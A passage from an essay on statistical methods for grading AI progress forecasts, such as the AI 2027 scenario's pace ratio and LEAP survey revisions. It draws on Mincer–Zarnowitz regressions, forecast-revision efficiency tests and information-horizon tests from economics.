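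Lifland and Kokotajlo expect such a slowdown and adjusted for it with the project's forecasting model. They first set the model so that, without any slowdown, the takeoff would happen on the dates implied by a 65% pace. Adding the slowdown back moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about six months later for the start date and a year later for the end date. This adjustment may be too large, since the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware research.

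Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland adopted the adjusted date as a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later. By April, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists new models and a shorter estimated doubling time for the time horizon among its reasons, but not the pace ratio. In August Kokotajlo took the 75% pace into account, and it moved the forecast by one month.

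Later evidence went against a constant ratio. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. On that one measure, progress that takes 24 months in the scenario took 19, a time ratio of about 1.26. Three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of reaching this level so soon.

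The November figure shows that the quantity that matters most for a takeoff can move at a very different pace from the February average. Because the two figures measure different quantities, they don't show that the whole scenario went from 65% to 126%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the new dates go somewhat too far, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

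### What the average hides

A pace ratio doesn't show whether the forecasters knew which capabilities would improve first. In the earlier example of two benchmarks, an even path has A gaining six points in the first six months and B gaining two. If they gain three and one, the pace of the total is 0.5, even though the forecasters were right that A would gain more. If both gain four, the pace is exactly 1, even though A didn't gain more than B as forecast.

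The separate ratios for AI 2027 range from about 0.2 for SWE-bench to 1.1 for revenue, so the "65% pace" is an average of predictions that came true on time and others that fell far behind. If every prediction were running equally slow, all the ratios would be near 0.65. Checking whether the things predicted to grow most did grow most would need many forecasts on a common scale, but the scenario's predictions are in percentage points, hours, dollars and units of computing power.

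## Regressing short-window progress on the long-range forecast

When the forecasts for many benchmarks share a scale, regressing realised gains on forecast gains can test whether experts knew which benchmarks would improve most. This is a variant of a method economists have used since the 1960s to grade forecasts of national income and inflation.

### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, studied predictions that business economists, banks, large companies and financial magazines had made about the economy, mostly for the years 1953 to 1963. With $P_t$ for the forecast for year $t$ and $A_t$ for the outcome, they fitted

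$$A_t = \alpha + \beta P_t + v_t$$

and tested the null hypothesis that $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ together. If it holds, the outcome equals the forecast on average, whether the forecast was high or low. A non-zero intercept with a slope of 1 means that the forecasts are off by a constant amount. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too far apart, because outcomes differ less than the forecasts do. A slope above 1 means that they are too close together.

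The slope matters even when forecasts are right on average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found that some of the bank's forecasts were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. Forecasts pulled toward a fixed number in this way tend to be too close together.

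Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

$$E(A-P)^2 = (\bar A - \bar P)^2 + (1-\beta)^2\sigma_P^2 + (1-r^2)\sigma_A^2$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar P$ are the means of outcomes and forecasts, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are their variances, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first part comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average, the second from a slope other than 1, and the third from error that a straight-line correction cannot remove. If experts underestimate progress by ten points on every benchmark, the first part is large and the other two are zero.

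Results can differ a lot between quantities. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a 1983 working paper, applied the joint test to quarterly surveys of forecasters that began in 1968. The inflation forecasts failed badly, while the forecasts of several other variables did much better.

### Why the regression needs gains

The obvious way to apply this to AI would be to regress benchmark scores at the target date on the forecast scores. That would make almost any forecaster look good. Here are four invented benchmarks, with all figures in percentage points:

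| Benchmark | Baseline | Forecast score | Actual score | Forecast gain | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 20 |

Regressing actual scores on forecast scores gives a slope of 1.14 and an $R^2$ of 0.95, so the fitted line accounts for 95% of the variation in actual scores. The slope is within one standard error of 1, so the forecasts would pass the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. But the good fit comes entirely from the baselines, which everyone could look up. Regressing realised gains on forecast gains gives a slope and an $R^2$ of exactly zero.

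Mincer and Zarnowitz found a milder version of this in real data. For the level of gross national product (GNP), three sets of forecasts had $R^2$ values of 0.97 to 0.995 and slopes of 0.93 to 0.96. For the yearly change in GNP, the same forecasts had $R^2$ values of 0.41 to 0.81 and slopes of 0.68 to 0.77. They attribute the near-perfect fit for levels to the strong trend in the series.

The problem is worse in short windows. Six months into a five-year forecast, many scores will still be close to where they started, so a regression on levels would mostly compare baselines with baselines. Regressing actual gains on forecast gains avoids this, but subtracting the baseline from both sides introduces another bias if the baseline is noisy.

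### One slope for each window

To see when a forecast's predictive power appears, divide the time up to the target date into windows with no gaps or overlaps, and run the regression once for each window $k$:

$$R_{ik} = a_k + b_k\,G_i + e_{ik}$$

The forecast gain $G_i$ always covers the whole period. Only the realised gain $R_{ik}$ changes from one window to the next.

The window slopes always add up to the full-period slope. With $\bar G$ for the average forecast gain, least squares gives

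$$b_k = \frac{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)\,R_{ik}}{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)^2}$$

The denominator is the same for every window, so adding the slopes means adding the numerators. A benchmark's gains in the separate windows sum to its gain over the whole period, $R_i$, and therefore

$$\sum_k b_k = \frac{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)\sum_k R_{ik}}{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)^2} = \frac{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)\,R_i}{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)^2} = b$$

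The intercepts add up in the same way. This follows from arithmetic and requires no assumption about the errors, so we can calculate each window's share of the full-period slope.

Suppose experts forecast gains on four benchmarks over 24 months, and the results are as follows:

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Realised, months 0–6 | Realised, months 6–24 | Realised, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
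| B | 20 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 30 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| D | 40 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

The average forecast gain is 25, so the deviations from it are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and their squares sum to 500. For the first six months the numerator is

$$(-15)(4) + (-5)(6) + (5)(12) + (15)(14) = 180$$

and the slope is 180/500 = 0.36. The same calculation gives 280/500 = 0.56 for the later window and 460/500 = 0.92 for the whole period. The first window accounts for 0.36/0.92, or 39%, of the full-period slope.

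The window slopes add up to the full-period slope only if every window uses the same benchmarks. Suppose a tester such as Epoch AI retires benchmark D after six months. The later slope, calculated from A, B and C, is 0.60. Adding it to the 0.36 from all four gives 0.96, which isn't the full-period slope for either set of benchmarks. With D left out of both windows, the slopes are 0.40 and 0.60, and their sum is the full-period slope for the remaining three. The slopes would also fail to add up if an updated forecast replaced the original halfway through, or if progress were measured in percentage growth, since growth rates compound instead of adding. Measuring progress in points or logits works.

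### Early, even and late

In the example, an even pace would put a quarter of the full-period slope, or 0.23, in the first six of the 24 months. Here are three ways to arrive at the same full-period slope:

| Pattern | Slope, months 0–6 | Slope, months 6–24 | Share in the first quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (the example) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| Even | 0.23 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.87 | 5% |

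In the early pattern, the differences that experts forecast appear sooner than they would at an even pace. The late pattern resembles the case discussed earlier, in which forecasts are right only at the end.

Shares are misleading when the full-period slope is close to zero. For example, slopes of 0.30 and −0.28 add up to 0.02, which would give the first window a share of 1,500%. The slopes themselves are more informative in that case. They show that benchmarks with higher forecast gains tended to gain more in the first window and less in the second.

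Some forecasts also don't imply an even pace in points. If all four benchmarks start at 10% and follow logistic paths to their forecast scores, the implied gains in the first six months are 2.0, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.1 points. Regressing these on the forecast gains gives a slope of 0.14, so a perfect forecast would have a first-window slope of 0.14 instead of 0.25. A tester who expects logistic paths can compare the observed slope with 0.14, or convert all the gains to logits and compare the slope with the window's share of the forecast period.

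### When everything speeds up

If a new training method had added five points to every benchmark in the first six months, the gains would have been 9, 11, 17 and 19. The slope would still be 0.36, but the intercept would rise from 0 to 5. The pace ratio would rise from 1.44 to 2.24, because the benchmarks would have gained 56 points in total instead of 36, compared with the 25 that an even path predicts. The experts would have missed the breakthrough but still known which benchmarks would improve most.

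The intercept absorbs a speed-up only if the speed-up adds about the same number of points to every gain. If the new method had doubled every gain, the slope would have doubled to 0.72, even though the experts knew no more than before. Real advances could do either, or something in between.

In the example, the benchmarks gained 100 points over the 24 months, 36 of them in the first six. The first quarter of the time therefore accounts for 36% of the progress, and its share of the slope, at 39%, is barely higher. The forecasts look front-loaded mainly because progress was faster early on. Comparing a window's share of the slope with its share of total progress, as well as with its share of the time, helps to separate front-loading in the forecasts from front-loading in the progress itself.

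The $R^2$ is another useful check, because multiplying all gains by the same factor doesn't change it. In the example it is 0.95 for the first window and 0.98 for the second, so by this measure the experts predicted the later differences slightly better than the early ones.

### Whether experts know more than the trend

A positive slope in the first window may only mean that experts looked at recent progress and expected more of the same. To test this, add each benchmark's past gain, $H_i$, as a second regressor:

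$$R_{ik} = a_k + b_k\,G_i + c_k\,H_i + e_{ik}$$

The slope $b_k$ now compares benchmarks that had the same past progress but different forecasts. We get the same slope if we first regress the forecast gains on past gains and then use only the residuals, the part of each forecast that the trend doesn't explain. The window slopes still add up if $H_i$ is the same in every window.

Suppose the four benchmarks had gained 3, 5, 10 and 12 points in the six months before the forecast. Adding these figures reduces the first-window slope on the forecast from 0.36 to −0.07, while the coefficient on past progress is 1.33. Anyone who had extended the trend would have predicted the first six months as well as the experts did. (Four benchmarks are far too few to estimate three coefficients reliably, so this only shows how the calculation works.)

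The forecasts in this example still count as short-range, but a planner could have got everything in them from a chart of past scores.

The economic forecasters of the 1950s did considerably better than this. Mincer and Zarnowitz compared the forecasters' predictions with a statistical extrapolation of each series. For changes in GNP, the three sets of forecasts explained between 36% and 79% of the variation that the extrapolation left unexplained, while the extrapolation explained at most 11% of the variation that the forecasts left unexplained. The forecasters had apparently used most of the information in the trend and added a good deal of their own. The result was reversed for business spending on plant and equipment, where the forecasts explained only 4% of what the extrapolation left unexplained, and the extrapolation explained 53% of what the forecasts left unexplained.

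The forecasters' own contribution also tended to shrink for more distant dates. In one set of industrial production forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual changes, after accounting for the extrapolation, fell from 0.74 one quarter ahead to 0.53 four quarters ahead. Mincer and Zarnowitz suggest that surveys of investment plans, government budgets and informed judgement are all most useful at short range. However, the same forecasters' predictions of changes in GNP showed no such decline.

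### How uncertain the slopes are

Most AI surveys cover few benchmarks, and the AI 2025 survey had only four on a common scale. A regression with two coefficients fitted to four benchmarks has two degrees of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual two. In the main example, the standard error of the first-window slope is 0.057, which gives an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. That interval includes the even-pace figure of 0.23, so the regression can't rule it out despite an $R^2$ of 0.95.

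A more direct test, possible once the whole period is over, subtracts a quarter of each benchmark's total gain from its gain in the first six months. If progress was even, these differences should be unrelated to the forecast gains. Here they are 1, 1.5, 4 and 4.5, and regressing them on the forecast gains gives a slope of 0.13, which is 0.36 minus 0.23. The interval, 0.01 to 0.25, just excludes zero. This test is more precise because each benchmark in the example missed its fitted line by the same amount in both windows, so part of that error cancels out in the subtraction.

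Shuffling the realised gains among the benchmarks also tests the slope, without assumptions about the shape of the errors. If the forecasts held no information, all 24 ways of assigning the four gains to the four benchmarks would be equally likely. The actual assignment gives the highest slope, which would happen by luck 1 time in 24, or about 4%. That is the lowest probability this test can give with four benchmarks; with five, the lowest would be 1 in 120. Both this test and the intervals treat benchmarks as independent, so they overstate the evidence if a single new model can raise several scores at once.

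Repeating the survey adds observations, but if their scoring windows overlap, they provide less information than the same number of independent observations. Suppose a panel makes new forecasts every month and a tester scores each set over the following six months. Two consecutive windows share five of their six months, so one surprising release can affect six observations in a row. The errors are then correlated, so ordinary standard errors are too small.

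The usual remedy in finance is a correction that the economists Hansen and Hodrick published in 1980. It adds the covariances between overlapping observations to the variance. For windows of $h$ months and forecasts made monthly, the overlap extends over $h-1$ observations. If the monthly surprises are independent and equally large, two errors whose starting dates are $j$ months apart have a correlation of $(h-j)/h$. When the forecasts themselves barely change from month to month, the variance is therefore larger than the ordinary formula suggests by a factor of

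$$1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\frac{h-j}{h} = h$$

For six-month windows, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{6}$ (about 2.4) times the ordinary one. Sixty monthly surveys would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

The correction has to estimate these covariances from the same data, so it works poorly when the windows are long compared with the sample. *Yield Spreads and Interest Rate Movements* (Campbell and Shiller, 1989 working paper, published in a journal in 1991) used windows of up to ten years with only 35 years of data. Campbell and Shiller simulated 1,000 artificial histories in which the theory they were testing was true, and found that corrected standard errors still greatly understated the uncertainty when the overlap was large. The problem is at least as serious for AI forecasts. LEAP began in June 2025, so by December 2026 it had room for only three non-overlapping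 six-month windows.

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, used a procedure that would suit a repeated AI survey. They ran a separate regression across companies for each year's forecasts, averaged the slopes, and calculated the standard error from how much the slopes varied from year to year, with the Hansen–Hodrick correction for overlap. The standard error can then reflect shocks that hit many companies in the same year, because those shocks make the slopes vary between years.

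With several windows, the best-looking one may also stand out by chance. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, developed a joint version of the Mincer–Zarnowitz test for forecasts of percentiles at several distances. They obtain its critical values by resampling blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the correlation within each block. If the forecasts fail the joint test, the tester can see which distances contributed most. The paper also includes a version with extra predictors, which serves the same purpose as adding past progress.

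### Company earnings

Stock analysts forecast company earnings for the next year and for the longer term, and their forecasts can be checked against decades of results. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (Li and Wang, 2023) uses monthly data from 1988 to 2019 for the S&P 500 index. Analysts' one-year forecasts predict earnings growth over the following year with an $R^2$ of 0.73. For growth between the first and second years, the $R^2$ is 0.08 even when a long-term forecast is added, and for growth between the second and third years it is 0.07.

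Even those small figures overstate what the analysts knew about later years. The coefficient on the long-term forecast is about −2.2 for the second year, so growth was lower when analysts were more optimistic. An $R^2$ doesn't show the direction of a relation, so it is worth reporting the slope too. The one-year forecasts also fail the Mincer–Zarnowitz test despite their excellent fit. Their slope is 1.20 with a standard error of 0.06, and analysts expected growth to average 10.3%, but it averaged 7.2%.

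One explanation Li and Wang offer is that companies give guidance about their near-term results. AI experts may have a similar advantage if they hear about systems close to release. But unlike a window regression, this evidence follows one index over time instead of comparing many companies, and its best predictor for the first year is a forecast for that year, not a long-range one.

Chan and colleagues came closer when they sorted American companies into five groups by analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth and followed each group's actual growth from 1982 to 1998. These forecasts generally refer to the next three to five years. The table gives the median growth per year for the groups with the lowest and highest forecasts.

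| | Lowest group | Highest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' long-term forecast | 6.0% | 22.4% | 16.4 points |
| Actual growth, first year | 5.1% | 18.3% | 13.2 |
| Actual growth, second year | 4.7% | 16.4% | 11.7 |
| Actual growth, years 1–5 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 7.5 |

These are yearly rates, so an even pace would give the same gap in every window. The actual gap is 80% of the forecast gap in the first year but 46% over five years, so it seems to be concentrated early.

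A company drops out of these figures if it disappears or if its earnings at the start of the window are negative, so each row covers a different set of companies and the rows may not be directly comparable. The effect is visible in the highest group, where median growth was 18.3% in the first year and 16.4% in the second, but 11.5% a year over the first three years. If the same companies were in every figure, growth in the third year would have been only 0.7%.

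Chan and colleagues also treated each group as a single portfolio weighted by company size, which let them include companies with losses and companies that later vanished. The gap was then only 1.0 point in the first year and 3.3 points a year over five years. Companies with low forecasts often started from depressed earnings and recovered quickly. The early pattern disappears with this measure, so the conclusion depends on how one handles low or negative starting earnings and missing companies.

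Their regressions use the same long-term forecast for several windows and include eight other predictors, among them past sales growth. For sales growth, the slope on the forecast is 0.30 in the first year and 0.12 a year in years two to five. The average weighted by window length is 0.16, close to the 0.15 they estimated for all five years together. The first year accounts for about 38% of the sum of the yearly slopes, but only 20% of the time. For earnings, which the analysts were forecasting, the slopes are around 0.1 and none is distinguishable from zero.

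A simple rule based on dividend yields did almost as well as the analysts over five years. Companies that pay out more of their profits as dividends have less to invest in growth. The dividend yields of the extreme groups differed by 5.9 points, compared with a 7.5-point gap in actual growth. Chan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts add information only over shorter horizons.

Some long-range earnings forecasts perform better. In *What Drives Very Long-Run Cash Flow Expectations?*, Décaire and Guenzel (2024) studied the growth rates that analysts assume for the distant future when they value a company. They report that these rates contain different information from the three-to-five-year forecasts and strongly predict realised growth. A weak result at one distance therefore doesn't show that forecasters know little about another.

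### Interest rates

The bond market has the clearest example of a forecast that works over the long run and fails over the short run. According to the expectations theory of interest rates, a long-term rate is the average of the short-term rates that investors expect, plus a constant. If long-term rates are well above short-term ones, the theory implies that investors expect rates to rise. The gap between the two, called the yield spread, is therefore a forecast that anyone can calculate from bond prices.

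Campbell and Shiller tested two of its implications with American government bonds from 1952 to 1987. A wide spread should predict that the long-term bond's yield will rise over the life of the short-term bond, and that short-term rates will rise over the life of the long-term bond. They scaled both regressions so that the slope should be 1.

The short-window predictions had the wrong sign, as long-term yields tended to fall when they were predicted to rise. With one-month bonds as the short-term investment, the slope for the next month was −1.03 for six-month bonds, −1.38 for one-year bonds and −2.24 for three-year bonds. Over the whole life of the long-term bond, however, short-term rates almost always moved in the predicted direction, and the slopes were close to 1 for maturities above three or four years.

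Short-window slopes can be very imprecise even with 35 years of monthly data. For two-year bonds the estimated slope was −1.8, but 12% of the histories simulated with a true slope of 1 gave an estimate that low or lower. Campbell and Shiller still reject the theory for short windows because the failure appears across nearly all maturities and the simulations don't explain it.

This isn't quite the late pattern of a window regression, because the outcome is the long-term bond's yield in one test and short-term rates in the other. The slopes don't have to add up, so a negative slope in the short window doesn't imply a larger one later.

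An error in the long-term yield could also produce a negative slope. If the yield is temporarily too high, the spread is too wide, and the yield then falls as the error disappears. Campbell and Shiller found that simple versions of this explanation didn't fit the data. The data better matched a spread that moved in the right direction but about twice as far as it should have. Either investors misjudged how long changes in short-term rates would last, or the extra return they demanded for risk varied over time. Cochrane and Piazzesi, in *Bond Risk Premia*, later found that such extra returns are quite predictable, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.44.

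Survey answers about AI don't include a payment for risk, so that part of the explanation doesn't carry over, but overreaction could. Suppose experts correctly expect coding to improve more than robotics but exaggerate the difference by a factor of two. The slope over the full period will then be 0.5. If progress is even, the slope over the first tenth of the period will be 0.05, compared with 0.1 for a perfect forecast. A tester might conclude from that gap that the experts were poor at short range, when they had made the same mistake at every range.

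## Forecast revisions and how far ahead forecasts carry information

Window regressions need realised gains, so they can't yet test forecasts for future years. Two other kinds of test help with this. One uses the changes a panel makes to its forecast for a fixed target date, and some versions work long before that date. The other tests how far ahead forecasts still predict better than a simple rule.

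### Errors as sums of revisions

Suppose a panel forecasts the same score for the end of 2030 several times. Write $F_0$ for the first forecast and $F_1, \dots, F_{K-1}$ for the later ones, and let $F_K$ be the outcome $Y$ itself, which everyone knows by then. With $r_k = F_k - F_{k-1}$ for each revision, the error of the first forecast is the sum of all the revisions after it:

$$Y - F_0 = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K$$

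Suppose the panel forecasts a score of 60% in 2025, revises it to 68% in 2026 and 66% in 2028, and the score ends at 80%. The first forecast was 20 points too low. The 2026 revision accounts for 8 of those points, the 2028 revision for −2, and the gap between the 2028 forecast and the final score for 14. Like the adding-up of window slopes, this breakdown is arithmetic, so it holds for both good and bad forecasters.

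A forecast is efficient if it uses all the information available to its maker. Efficient revisions respond only to news, so they are uncorrelated with each other and their variances add up too:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - F_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{Var}(r_k)$$

Dividing each variance by the total gives the share of the news that arrived in each window. If the first six months usually bring 5% of the news about 2030, an official who sees slow progress in that period should change the 2030 forecast only a little, because most of what will decide the outcome is still unknown.

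This share measures something different from the window slope. If experts predicted the first six months perfectly, they would learn nothing new from those months and wouldn't revise their forecast for 2030.

### Whether revisions are predictable

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned the absence of correlation into a test. Forecasts are "weakly" efficient if nobody can predict their revisions or errors from earlier revisions. The simplest version regresses each revision on the one before:

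$$r_k = a + b\,r_{k-1} + u_k$$

For efficient forecasts, $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Suppose instead that $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0$, and the panel has just raised its forecast by four points. On average, it will raise the forecast by two points next time, one point the time after, and so on, for a total of four more points. The panel has so far responded to only half the news, and anyone who knows this pattern can estimate the remaining revisions.

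Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had described the same pattern, in which forecasters absorb shocks slowly and seem to dislike large, rapid changes.

Forecasters do not always revise too little. In *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014) regressed the final errors of Federal Reserve staff forecasts from 1975 to 2008 on the latest revision. A positive coefficient would mean that the staff had revised too little. The few significant coefficients, including two for economic growth, were all negative, so smaller revisions would have been more accurate. They also cite work by Lahiri and Sheng on average growth forecasts for the G7 countries,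 which found that forecasters often overreacted when forecasting far ahead and underreacted at middle horizons. An AI panel could similarly overreact in its 2040 forecasts and underreact in its 2028 forecasts.

A group's average forecast can change gradually even when each member revises all at once. Suppose an AI result justifies raising a forecast by 0.2, but half the panel hears of it in May and the other half in June. Each person makes one complete revision, while the average rises by 0.1 in each month. Researchers therefore need individual forecasts to tell whether people revised slowly or the news spread slowly.

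The test also requires forecasts stated as means or probabilities, whose revisions are unpredictable if the forecasts are efficient. Revisions to an efficient median can be predictable. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that a score will end at 30% and a 40% chance that it will end at 90%. The expert's median is 30%. Once the answer is known, the median either stays at 30% or rises by 60 points, so the average revision is +24 points even though the expert made no mistake.

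Median dates are even less suitable for testing whether forecasts are efficient. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about 6.6 years away, so an efficient forecaster would move the date a year later for every year in which the event doesn't happen. Testing the probability that the event happens by a fixed date avoids this problem.

This problem applies to the AI Futures Project's regular updates because they report median dates for automated coding. The April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and efficient forecasts usually do move in both directions. That update and the August one by Lifland and colleagues both moved the dates earlier, against the natural drift of a median date, but two revisions are far too few for a test.

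### Bounds across distances

Efficient forecasts made at different distances from the same target date must also be consistent with each other. Patton and Timmermann derive inequalities from this requirement in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2012). The average squared error must not fall as the distance grows, since a forecaster with more information could always have repeated the earlier forecast. The forecasts must also vary less at long distances, where forecasters know less about what makes one outcome differ from another.

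The second inequality doesn't involve the outcome, so it can expose a problem years before the target date. Here are invented forecasts for the end of 2030 on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Forecast in 2025 | Forecast in 2028 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| D | 70% | 60% | −10 |

The later forecasts should be at least as spread out as the earlier ones, but their variance is only a quarter as large. The revisions were also predictable, because the panel halved every difference it had forecast in 2025. If the same thing happened across many benchmarks, it would suggest, without waiting until 2030, that the panel had exaggerated the differences.

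Another bound limits the size of revisions. Let $L$ be the earlier forecast, $S$ the later one and $d = S - L$ the revision. The revision changes the average squared error by

$$E(Y-L)^2 - E(Y-S)^2 = 2E[(Y-L)\,d] - E[d^2]$$

Revising therefore helps only if $E[d^2]$ is no larger than $2E[(Y-L)\,d]$. A panel that always revises in the right direction, but more than twice as far as it should, would be more accurate if it left its forecasts unchanged. Patton and Timmermann state the bound with $Y$ in place of $Y - L$, which makes no difference for efficient forecasts because their revisions are uncorrelated with the earlier forecast.

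They also propose a regression that tests all the revisions together:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_0 F_0 + \beta_1 r_1 + \dots + \beta_{K-1} r_{K-1} + u$$

Efficiency implies that $\alpha = 0$ and every $\beta$ is 1. Having a separate coefficient for each window helps locate a problem in time. If the coefficient is above 1 for the first window's revision and 1 for the rest, forecasters underreacted to early news and handled later news correctly. When the outcome is not yet available, the latest forecast can replace it, with the final revision left out of the regressors.

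Keeping the target date fixed also helps when the pace of change varies. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the American economy, which became much steadier around 1984. Even a perfect forecaster could easily have had a larger expected error forecasting 1983 one year ahead than forecasting 1985 three years ahead. Comparing different forecasts for the same year avoids this problem, which matters for AI because a year of erratic progress would otherwise look like bad forecasting.

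Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the Federal Reserve forecasts and found departures from efficiency that the usual regressions often missed. But a test that doesn't use outcomes can only check whether forecasts are consistent with each other, so ideal forecasts of an invented series unrelated to the real one would pass.

### LEAP's repeated 2040 question

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked LEAP's panellists how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. They answer on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists give a probability for each level, and the institute calculates an expected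 level from these probabilities. The revision tests apply because the expected level is a mean.

The first survey ran in the summer of 2025 and the second about nine months later. The figures for experts and superforecasters cover the 264 people who answered both surveys, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the difference.

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Revision |
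|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These upward revisions don't refute efficiency. Efficient revisions average zero across everything that might have happened, but we see only what did happen, which may have been good news for AI. Revisions from 264 people are closer to one observation than to 264, because they all lived through the same nine months.

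The panel's uncertainty suggests how large a revision to expect. In 2026 experts put an average of 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. Splitting the other 30% into 20% on level 7 and 10% on level 6 reproduces the mean of 8.06 and gives a variance of about 1.28. An efficient forecaster expects the sum of all future revisions to have that variance. Nine months is a twentieth of the fifteen years to 2040, so if news arrives evenly, one nine-month revision has a variance of 0.064 and a typical size of about 0.25 of a level.

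The experts' 0.20 is therefore ordinary, and the superforecasters' 0.39 is large but not shocking. (The true yardstick is somewhat smaller than 0.25, since the average distribution includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own doubt.)

The individual changes are harder to reconcile with efficiency. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Even if nobody else had moved, the average squared revision would be at least 0.26, which is a fifth of the total variance, although only a twentieth of the time had passed. Many people probably forgot their first answer and made up a new one that differed for no particular reason. Such noise mostly cancels out in a group average, but it would make an individual's upward revision more likely to be followed by a downward one.

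A long run of upward revisions would be much stronger evidence. If rises and falls are equally likely, five rises in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time. By then a panellist could have predicted the next rise from the previous ones and should already have included it in the forecast. LEAP is a three-year survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, so repeating the question every nine months would give only four revisions, and four rises in a row would happen by luck about 6% of the time.

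Rises and falls aren't always equally likely, though. Suppose panellists see a 10% chance in each period of a disaster that would lower the expected level by 0.9, such as a war that stops chip production. For their revisions to average zero, the forecast has to rise by 0.1 in each period without the disaster, and the chance of five such rises in a row is 59%. This explanation works only for small revisions. With the same 10% chance, repeated rises of 0.39 would require a possible fall of 3.5 levels, which would take the superforecasters' forecast from nearly level 8 to below level 5.

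Clements (1996) suggests pooling revisions across target events when there are only a few forecasts for each. LEAP has many questions to pool, but their answers may be correlated, so the number of separate periods still limits what the test can show.

### Where information ends

Revision tests can show that forecasters handle news well without showing that their long-range forecasts are useful. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, test whether forecasts are useful by comparing them with the long-run average of the quantity being forecast. If growth averages 2% a year, anyone can forecast 2% for every future year, so an expert's forecast carries information only if it is more accurate than that.

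Write $F_{t+h|t}$ for the forecast made at time $t$ for a date $h$ periods later, and $\mu$ for the long-run mean. The null hypothesis is that forecasts at distance $h$ are uninformative:

$$E(Y_{t+h} - F_{t+h|t})^2 \;\ge\; E(Y_{t+h} - \mu)^2$$

At the boundary, the variance of the forecast errors equals the variance of the outcome. For an efficient forecast, the variance of the errors is the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the forecasts. The two can therefore be equal only if the forecasts never vary, meaning that the forecaster always gives the mean.

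One test compares the two sides directly. The other, called an encompassing test, asks how much weight the forecast deserves when one combines it with the average outcome $\bar Y$:

$$Y_{t+h} = \lambda_h F_{t+h|t} + (1-\lambda_h)\,\bar Y + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

The test is to regress outcomes on forecasts with a free intercept and check whether the slope is zero or positive. This is the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with a null slope of 0 instead of 1. The standard errors have to allow for overlapping forecast periods.

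The tester starts with the shortest distance. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the forecasts are informative at that distance, and the tester moves on to the next one. The information horizon is the last distance before the first one at which the test fails to reject.

The two tests can disagree when forecasts are biased, because the intercept in the regression absorbs a constant bias. For consumer spending in Germany, the direct comparison found information only about the current quarter, while the regression found it up to three quarters ahead. The regression was also more reliable in small simulated samples. When 50 forecasts contained no information, the direct comparison wrongly detected it in 13% of samples and the regression in 4%, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

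Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to the average forecasts of professional economists for the G7 countries and the euro area between 1996 and 2016. For quarterly GDP growth, the median information horizon was 1.5 quarters by direct comparison and two quarters by the regression. The surveys went up to six quarters ahead, so the tests could not detect any information over most of that range. At longer ranges, the forecasters seem to have fallen back on the historical average. In 2016, their longer-range forecasts for American inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly its average over the period.

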